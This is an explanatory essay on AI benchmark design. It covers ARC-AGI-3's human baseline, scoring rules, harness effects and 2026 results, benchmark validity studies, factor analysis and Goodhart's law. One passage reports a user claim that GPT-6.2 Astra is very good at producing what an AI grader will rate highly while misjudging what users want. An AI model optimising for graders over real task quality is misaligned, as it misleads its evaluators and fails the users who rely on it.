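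Preparation is a problem here too. The training text would have to exclude every later edition or footnote that hints at the answer. More seriously, the developers would already know the theory, and could favour the right mathematics or stop an experiment when it looked promising, even without meaning to. The test also sets a standard that almost no person could meet. Einstein had already spent several years on the problem by 1911, and he needed four more. A system could fail the test and still learn new work as readily as most people do. A single pass or fail that may be years away would also give very little guidance to a developer who needs to know whether this month's model is better than last month's.

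### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release its next test in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will be about the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea, not just known ones. The foundation says it is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Its website says that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation, but this already looks doubtful, because in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The organisers see such results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through problems that someone has already stated precisely. It remains open whether AI can think of the problems.

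Invention will be harder to test than the games were. A game ends when the player wins, but no such signal marks a good new idea, so someone will have to judge the results or limit the tasks to ones a computer can score. The human baseline is also less clear. The people who completed ARC-AGI-3 games typically did so in about eight minutes, and most of them have probably never had an idea that nobody had had before. ARC Prize will have to decide what kind of invention is easy for ordinary people before it can count a machine's failure at it as a gap between machines and humans.

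## Setting the human baseline, the score and the test conditions

In September 2026 ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same private games of ARC-AGI-3. The main difference was the software around the model. Both percentages also depend on whose performance counts as 100% and on how the evaluator turns a count of moves into a score. ARC Prize has published enough detail about ARC-AGI-3 for anyone to work out how much each choice matters.

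### Which people?

For ARC-AGI-1, Chollet and colleagues report that two human testers scored 97% and 98%. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the public puzzles to 1,729 people recruited online. With three attempts at each puzzle, participants solved an average of 76% of the easier public set and 64% of the harder one. o3 scored 75.7% later that year, far below the two testers but above the online average for the harder public puzzles, although it was tested on a different, hidden set.

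Both human figures are useful. The testers' scores show what capable people can do when they try hard. The online average is closer to what a typical person does on an ordinary day, when some people lose interest. LeGris and colleagues also found that 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person, so a low average does not mean that people can't solve the puzzles.

Claims that a machine has overtaken people often rest on weak evidence. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and machines reliably. They also published a checklist for designing and reporting a baseline, with items such as how researchers recruited participants and what they told them.

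Which people to compare a machine with depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays without supervision should compare it with radiologists. A laboratory testing whether a machine learns as readily as a person should compare it with people who have no special training, because much of an expert's advantage comes from experience. The best performer's score is a poor baseline for either purpose. It usually owes something to luck, and it depends on how many people were tested, since the best of 500 will probably beat the best of ten.

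### The ARC-AGI-3 panel

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. The final set has 135 games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They played each game only once, without instructions, and nobody mentioned AI or ARC Prize to them. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30.

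Few AI benchmarks describe their human baseline in this much detail, but some of the rules slightly favour people. The organisers discarded sessions from people who rushed through game after game, apparently having misunderstood the $5 payments. They also did not count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. Evaluators would not normally discard a model's run for lack of effort.

About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, which is true because it selected them this way. The requirement is also fairly easy to meet. With ten people trying it, a game that only one person in five could finish would still pass 62% of the time, and a game that only one in ten could finish would pass 26% of the time.

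Completion rates varied widely across the 25 public games. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35. Overall, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. Many of those who didn't finish still got far. In BP35, for example, another eight people completed between six and eight of the nine levels.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast that ARC Prize drew at launch, 100% for people and less than 1% for AI, "basically p-hacking". This normally means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The charge is too strong, since ARC Prize published its rules, but the two numbers do measure different things. The 100% means that somebody could finish each game, while the 1% measures how efficiently a machine played. momom2 estimates from ARC Prize's graphs that an average person would score between 40% and 80% on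 the machines' scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the figure at 48% for the public games. A gap between 48% and less than 1% is still enormous, so the publicity exaggerated a real difference.

### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, a machine had to match the second-best first-time player to score 100% on a level. The Decoder explains that ARC Prize left out the best player to exclude outliers. After nearly a million scorecards from the public games, ARC Prize found that luck still had too much influence. In at least one level, players had to guess early on which option was better, and a wrong guess made the lowest number of moves impossible. If the second-best player guessed right, everyone who guessed wrong lost points, however well they played afterwards.

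On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the reference for each level to the median player among those who finished it, ranked by number of actions (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses whichever of the two middle players took more actions. In r11l, where all ten players finished, the reference for the last level therefore moved from second place to sixth.

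When only two or three people finish a level, the reference is second place under either rule. This applies to the last level of BP35, which two people completed. The change therefore makes a machine's task easier mainly on levels that many people can do.

The median also leaves out everyone who failed the level. The reference for the end of BP35 comes from two unusually successful players out of 14, so a machine that matches it has done much better than the median person who tried the game.

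### Turning actions into a score

An action is any move, click or other input that affects the game. ARC Prize compares the machine's number of actions with the human reference, level by level:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human reference is 10 actions, the scores are:

| Machine's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
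| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Before April the maximum score was 100%, so a machine that took eight actions scored the same as one that took ten. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the paper's text and the current documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 1/21, or about 5%, and the last for 6/21, or about 29%. ARC Prize wanted the easy opening levels to count for little because a player can sometimes pass them by chance. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a machine that finishes only the first five of six levels gets at most 15/21, or about 71%, however fast it is.

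ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level because one poor level could pull down the score for an otherwise excellent game. Suppose a machine takes 20 actions on level 3, where the reference is 10, and is far more efficient than people on the other five levels. It would score 89% under the old rule. Under the new rule, extra credit from the other levels raises its average to 102%, which ARC Prize caps at 100%. A perfect score therefore no longer means that the machine matched people on every level.

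The squaring has a larger effect. ARC Prize adapted its measure from one used in robot navigation, which compares a robot's path with a reference path, and added the square because half marks seemed too generous for a machine that takes twice as many actions as a person. Squaring can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A takes twice as many actions as people on every level, while model B matches people in three games out of ten and completes nothing in the other seven. A leads by 50% to 30% without the square, but B leads by 30% to 25% with it.

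It also makes the score less useful for developers whose systems are still weak. A developer who cuts a model's actions from 50 to 25, against a human reference of 10, gains 12 points on that level, while cutting them from 20 to 10 gains 75. momom2 makes the same complaint, that the measure is most informative about systems that already play nearly as well as people.

To limit the cost of testing, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the last row of the table would therefore not receive its 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this loss as negligible because such a slow level would earn so little. But players must complete each level to reach the next, so a stopped model also loses the score for every later level. Suppose the human reference is 10 actions on each of six levels, and a model needs 60 actions on level 2 but matches the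 reference on the rest. It would score 91% if allowed to continue, but 5% if stopped after 50 actions on level 2.

Under this rule, a model that took a long time to understand a game but then played it well would look almost the same as one that never understood it. A model could plausibly play this way. ARC Prize later observed that once leading models understand a game's mechanics, they usually play about as efficiently as people.

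### Thinking, money and electricity

The score counts only actions, not reasoning, computing power, money or energy. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that intelligence could be measured against many resources and calls its reliance on actions alone an "opinionated decision". One advantage is that actions mean the same thing for a person and a machine. Each action also gives the player new information about the game, so counting actions gives a rough measure of what Chollet called experience. It also penalises a program that simply tries everything. But a machine can consider millions of possible moves internally before it makes one, and the score does not penalise this.

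Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. If they finished 42% of the games, as they did in the public set, each finished game cost about $35. On that assumption, Astra cost roughly ten times as much per game as people did.

ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a player's brain uses, at 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, costs 0.6 cents per session, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. It is hard to see why ARC Prize considers this a closer comparison with AI than wages, because the cost of running a model is based on its maker's retail prices, which have to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit as well as electricity. Comparing those prices with the cost of the brain's energy alone makes the model look about half a million times as expensive.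 A fair comparison would use energy for both, but ARC Prize does not report how much energy Astra used.

Machines were already cheaper than people on some earlier puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per puzzle, whereas people had received $5 per puzzle plus $115 to $150 for turning up.

Reducing a model's reasoning does not necessarily save money in a game. Astra's score of 62.7% came from its highest reasoning setting, and that run cost $26,098. In the same set-up with reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% but the run cost $49,791, probably because the model made many more moves and had to reprocess the game's history each time. It scored even lower, 17.5%, on the low reasoning setting. ARC Prize publishes only one run per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Its policy limits each run to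 $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs it lists cost more.

### What a model remembers between moves

The software that ARC Prize used for its official scores gave the model the screen as text, and the model reasoned about it in private and replied with an action. The software passed the visible reply on to the next turn but discarded the private reasoning, so the model lost any plan or conclusion that it hadn't written in its reply.

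The model could also lose its record of earlier play. OpenAI found that the software dropped the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record held at most about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of a game called vc33, so a model playing at the same pace would have lost the first screens of that level before finishing it.

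In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this had made its GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. The company switched to two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off the start. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

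Both of those figures are for the 25 public games. The 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard is for the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the Opus 5 score comes from the semi-private games. If the new settings had improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score by the same proportion on the semi-private games, it would have scored about 22%, still behind Opus 5. This is a rough guess, since nobody reported such a run.

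The sources disagree about which of the two sets is harder. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier. The scores support the second description. With the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both did better on the public games. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

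### One interface, or each maker's own?

ARC Prize first told OpenAI that its official scores used one standard approach for every model, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then said he would still exclude software that was made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but would accept general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as ARC Prize reported them and their cost. He conceded that this could give some models an advantage.

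Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the model maker's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarising a long record. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

A single interface is useful because it shows how models compare when they have the same help, and because everyone can read the notes the models rely on. By contrast, the reasoning that a Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize. The Standard harness also provides all the information needed to win, so a sufficiently capable model should be able to decide what to write down. Astra did this rather well. In a game called s5i5, it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3;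 retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each instruction identifies a coloured mechanism.

But the same interface may not suit every model equally. ARC Prize had already changed its instructions once after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to them differently from other models. Companies also train their models for particular conditions. OpenAI trains its models to solve problems with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for and that OpenAI's customers rarely encounter.

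The human baseline is another reason to prefer the Provider Adapter, because the human participants kept their thoughts from one move to the next. A chess player under the Standard harness would have to forget everything after each move and continue from a record of the game and a few notes. The higher score, from the Provider Adapter, therefore seems fairer for comparing a machine's learning with a person's, though the lower Standard score is more useful for comparing models that must all work through the same simple interface.

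Memory made far more difference than extra reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Much of the reasoning in the Standard runs seems to have gone into rediscovering what the model had already figured out.

momom2 had compared the original ban on harnesses to forbidding a model to reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1, and expected the games to become easy once models organised their own work. *ARC-AGI-3* itself pointed out that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique before companies built it into their models, and predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would follow. Keeping reasoning and compaction fit that description.

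A comparison with people should still exclude some forms of help. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. The human participants had no such tools, or even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

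### From under 1% to 100%

All the scores below are for the semi-private games. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official |
| Between April and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Official |
| Between April and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official |
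| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | Provider Adapter |

The last three scores still stood in early December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the Provider Adapter for its 100%. The results page does not give a harness for Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.2. The page lists the higher of the first Astra's two scores, so the other models' figures are probably also their best results. Claude Opus 5 might have scored higher than 30.2%, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test it at only one reasoning setting.

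The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI announced the age of AGI based on the 99.9% score. The headline is only partly right. The Provider Adapter added 37 points, but it only let the model keep its own thoughts and supplied no knowledge of the games. Under the official conditions, without the adapter, Astra raised OpenAI's best score from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in less than two months.

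Squaring exaggerates this rise somewhat, since a model that takes five times as many actions as people starts from 4% instead of 20%. But squaring can't account for most of the change. A model that completed every level within the limit of five times the human number of actions would score at least 4%, so the models that scored below 1% in March must have failed to complete most levels.

Many models still score near the bottom. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October. The test is therefore still useful for choosing among smaller or cheaper models.

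### Fewer actions than people

Astra beat the human reference on 96% of levels. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human reference. ARC Prize had expected that even a machine able to finish the games would need to explore much more than a person.

The result shows that a machine can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game with less interaction than the median successful player needs. That rules out blind trial and error as an explanation. It also meets the standard that *ARC-AGI-3* set for beating the benchmark: matching human action efficiency on games the machine had never seen.

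It is weaker evidence that Astra learns more efficiently than people in Chollet's sense, because his formula would also count everything Astra had learned in training, perhaps including similar games. The people also had less reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid them for finishing a game, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than working it out. A machine that reasons at length before each action will tend to use fewer actions than a person who understands the game equally well. To separate the effect of incentives from that of understanding, ARC Prize could pay a new group of people for using few actions and see how far the human reference falls.

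ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Games with fixed rules and definite endings test only a small part of that ability. A person starting a new job, for example, may have to decide what counts as success. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra was still far from doing so.

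## Checking what a score predicts

GPT-6 Astra finished unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person who completed them. To conclude that it would also learn an unfamiliar job quickly, we have to assume that the games measure a general ability to learn. Psychologists test assumptions like this by checking whether a test's scores are repeatable, agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, differ from scores on tests of other abilities, and predict performance outside the test.

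### How often researchers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often people who build language model benchmarks do any of this. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then removed most of the unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine specialists checked the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

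About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, 35% compared it with similar benchmarks, and 32% included a human baseline. Only 16% used a margin of error or a statistical test when comparing models.

These figures are based on what researchers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if they never defended its validity in their paper. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review excluded tests that companies publish without peer review, and these tests often appear in product announcements.

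Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient source of questions can produce misleading scores. The AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore won't predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers, which are difficult for language models.

### Does the score repeat?

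The simplest check is to rerun the same test and see how much the score changes. A more demanding check is to change the selection of tasks. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into one index, did this shortly after GPT-6 Astra came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later, the firm dropped a saturated test and added others, and the lead shrank to two points, 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and the models tied at 53.

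The firm had good reasons for the changes, such as increasing the share of private tests. But a five-point lead that disappears after a reasonable change of tests is poor evidence that one model is more intelligent than the other.

A developer can learn more from errors that recur than from an average score, because they point to something specific that the system gets wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) put 100 commonsense questions to eight models several times. All eight models got three of the questions wrong every time and ten others right every time. People repeat their mistakes too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants answered the same questions about everyday cause and effect twice, and the correlation between their two results was 0.60. Changing one word in a question could cause both people and models to make mistakes.

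### Agreement and difference

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did the next two checks together, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or social bias. They set aside four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on how the models formatted their answers.

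They calculated a rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 tests. This is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should agree more closely than a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

Scores on reasoning tests correlated with one another, but often correlated just as strongly with scores on knowledge tests. A laboratory that uses a reasoning benchmark to guide its work may therefore be measuring something much broader than reasoning. Comparing scores this way can distinguish concepts when the tests measure different things. For example, models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, as the test designers had expected.

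The same comparison can show that a test is mislabelled. BBQ is a popular test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to decide who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons carelessly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on the reasoning tests than to their ranking on other tests of bias.

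Tests graded by a language model also tended to rank models alike, whatever the tests were supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues examined three benchmark labels and found that a shared format predicted agreement between tests' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label.

### One factor behind many scores

Tests of different abilities may agree because some models are better than others at nearly everything. Factor analysis, the method behind Spearman's *g*, estimates how far a single hidden quantity could account for the agreement:

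1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two columns.
3. Look for one quantity, called a factor, that would produce those correlations. Each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.
4. If large correlations are left over, add a second factor, and so on.

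Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The factor then predicts correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 between them. Squaring a loading gives the share of variation in that benchmark's scores that the factor explains, so here it explains 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average.

Real figures for language models can be higher. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used a related method on a smaller collection and found nearly 80%. In people, *g* typically explains 40% to 50%. But the result depends on the models and tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted better than one.

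A large common factor can appear in models' scores even if the models have no general ability like a person's. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Larger models with more training likewise tend to do better at both history and algebra, even if the two have little in common inside the model. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the factor and model size, so size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the factor. The amount and quality of training text probably account for much of the rest.

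Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few originals, so a thousand models provide far less independent evidence than a thousand people. Models from the same company can also share strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the name "Claudiness" for a pattern typical of Anthropic's models, which were better at long tasks with software tools and worse at mathematics and images than expected from their general level.

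A model that scores well on every test may still find different questions hard than people do. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested people and 25 models on questions about buildings, such as matching a floor plan to a photograph. The difficulty of each question type for people was only weakly related to its difficulty for models, with a rank correlation of 0.33. On several types, people got only about a third of the answers right, so guessing may have made their difficulty ranking less reliable. A developer who wants human-like AI should still look at this correlation as well as the total score, because a model's total can rise without the questions it finds hard becoming more like those people find hard.

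### Rating what each question demands

Correlations between whole benchmarks don't show a developer why a model failed a particular question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating what individual questions demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. A question rates 0 on a scale if it doesn't need that ability at all, and 5 or more if it needs a great deal of it.

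In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings were close to those that five people had agreed on, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. The team then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right, much as METR defines its time horizon.

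A model with an ability of 2 in logic and 4 in natural science will probably fail a question that demands 4 in logic and 1 in science, because its logic ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to make such predictions for each model. Given two questions, the program gave better odds to the one the model got right than to the one it got wrong 84% of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on benchmarks left out of its training. Guessing would achieve 50%. A language model trained on the text of the questions did as well on familiar kinds but fell to 69% on new benchmarks. A benchmark's average score can't be used to predict which questions a model will get right, because it gives every question the same odds.

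The 75% is useful but modest, and it was only 71% for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. The ratings are perhaps more valuable for explaining results. They showed that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made heavy demands on most of the other abilities. Larger models gained mainly in knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gained in logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding people. A single common factor would not separate these gains. However, the questions were all text, and the scales do not fully cover navigation or tasks where the system acts and sees what happens, so the scales could not have predicted a score on ARC-AGI-3.

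### Unsolved mathematics and simple games

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto asked how a model that worked on the mathematician Paul Erdős's unsolved problems could score so low, when refuting an Erdős conjecture no longer seemed remarkable for a leading model. According to OpenAI, Sol had also run the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself.

The gap is smaller than Sol's score of 7.8% suggests, because the score measures efficiency. A model that completed every level with 3.6 times as many moves as the human reference would get about the same score, so Alberto was wrong to conclude from it that Sol solved fewer than one game in ten. The testing software also lowered Sol's score, but even with OpenAI's own settings, Sol reached only 38% on the public games.

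Failures also lower a benchmark score, but they don't diminish a mathematical discovery. A mathematician who solves one open problem after failing at 99 can become famous, while a player who finishes one game in 100 scores at most 1%. News of a solved conjecture therefore shows what a model can do at its best, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 score is an average over every game, including those where the model makes no progress.

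A conjecture also comes with an exact statement and a large literature, whereas the games come without even a goal. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such guidance matters by giving models the same 60 research projects with different amounts of help. At its highest setting, Sol scored 71.8 out of 100 with the full method and 51.6 with only the goal and the data. The average across 18 combinations of model and software fell from 50.9 to 26.6. Nearly all of that drop came when the instructions still named the method but left out the detailed steps, so the models struggled mainly to turn an approach into a working procedure.

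This matches ARC Prize's account of Sol's games, which Alberto quotes. Sol almost always worked out a game's basic mechanics, but lost because it could not combine what it had learned into a long plan. So the low score probably reflects a real weakness in planning, which the missing memory made worse. The weakness did not last for this kind of system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that two months later the company's next major model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest level and 99.9% on the games.

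In July, Sol could do advanced mathematics but scored only 7.8% on a test of mastering new games efficiently, so a developer who used either result to predict the other would have been wrong.

### Level on an index, apart at work

Testing models on work that someone needs done is a more direct way to check what a score predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost the same on Artificial Analysis's index. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that Fable led at its maximum setting and that both models scored 62 when Fable ran at a lower one.

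Tests built around professional work separated the models more clearly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for a set of legal assignments. A model has to find the relevant facts in several documents, and a serious error, such as an invented citation, results in a score of zero. Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, for about a sixth of the cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, Astra led by 5.5 points.

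thezvi, however, reports mostly negative feedback from Astra's users. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and says it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The legal assignments came with detailed briefs, so they were a poor test of whether a model can work out what someone meant.

Companies also choose which results to publish, and success at legal work may not carry over to accountancy. An accountancy firm would benefit from testing both models on its own files. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a small trial of this kind, in which a staff member chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done and gave them to leading AI agents.

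One pair of models cannot show that an index is useless. An index may distinguish a 2023 model from a 2026 one but be no help in choosing between this month's two best, whose scores are nearly equal. To find out how well an index predicts performance on real work, someone would have to compare many models' scores with their results on a large amount of that work. The Remote Labor Index could supply some of it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's.

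### Right once and right every time

Employers also need work to be right every time, which a score from single attempts does not measure. A model can score 97% on every run and still fail different questions each time. Evaluators can measure this consistency by counting only the questions that a model gets right on every attempt. IBTimes UK reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts in a test based on real spreadsheets and reports.

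Small error rates compound over repeated tries. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. For 23 tries, it is about 50%. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would still score 97% if a question counted only when every try was right.

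A developer needs the single-try score as well as the stricter figure, because the stricter figure alone does not show which kind of error a model makes. Astra's 62.5% would fit a model that lacks an ability and always fails the same 37.5% of questions. It would also fit a model that gets each of those questions right four times out of five, which would score 92.5% on single tries and needs to become more dependable.

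Long assignments give a model many chances to fail. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers a test built from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The stronger models tended to satisfy the obvious requirements and miss details that could be found only by combining several sources. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a test of junior bankers' work with an average of 150 criteria per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best model tested, produced a useful starting point in 16% of cases, or 13% when it had to do so in all three runs. None of the models' work was ready to send to a client. Even a model that met each of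 150 independent criteria 99% of the time would meet all of them on only 22% of tasks. A human banker would presumably miss a few as well, so a strict pass rate needs a human baseline under the same rule.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn test designers about the same effect. A question made of ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, is harder than a single sum but requires no more mathematical ability. A low score on such a test may reflect carelessness rather than a lack of understanding, and a developer would need to fix the two differently.

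The way people give instructions also affects how well a model performs. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the performance of 15 leading models fell by an average of 39% when they received the same instructions over several messages instead of one. Most benchmarks use a single message, but few managers give all their instructions at once.

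### Questions to ask about a higher score

Suppose a company announces that its new model has risen from 60% to 75% on a reasoning benchmark and is therefore more human-like. A reader should ask whether the 15-point gain is clearly larger than the score's normal variation between runs and between sets of questions. If scores on other reasoning tests also rose while the score on a capital cities quiz did not, the company has some evidence of better reasoning. If all the scores rose together, the gains may just come from the model being larger. The evidence of better reasoning is stronger if the new model can also do a task outside the benchmark that the old one could not, and someone named that task beforehand.

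A model can reason better without becoming more like a person. To judge whether it has become more human-like, a reader also needs to know how much experience it needed and whether it now finds the same things easy and hard as people do. If a model gains its 15 points on problems most people can't solve, but still fails problems a child could solve, it has become more capable and less human-like.

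In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls this kind of unevenness "jagged". He considers Fable 5.2 almost an AGI for intellectual work on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. Gaps that are hard to describe are also hard to write test questions for, so a reader should ask whether someone who knows the job has watched the model do it.

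## What happens when the measure is optimised

A score may predict good work well until people start trying to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Officials had found a steady link between interest rates and the amount of money in circulation, but the link broke down when they tried to use it to control that amount. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, quotes Goodhart's conclusion that such a pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s.

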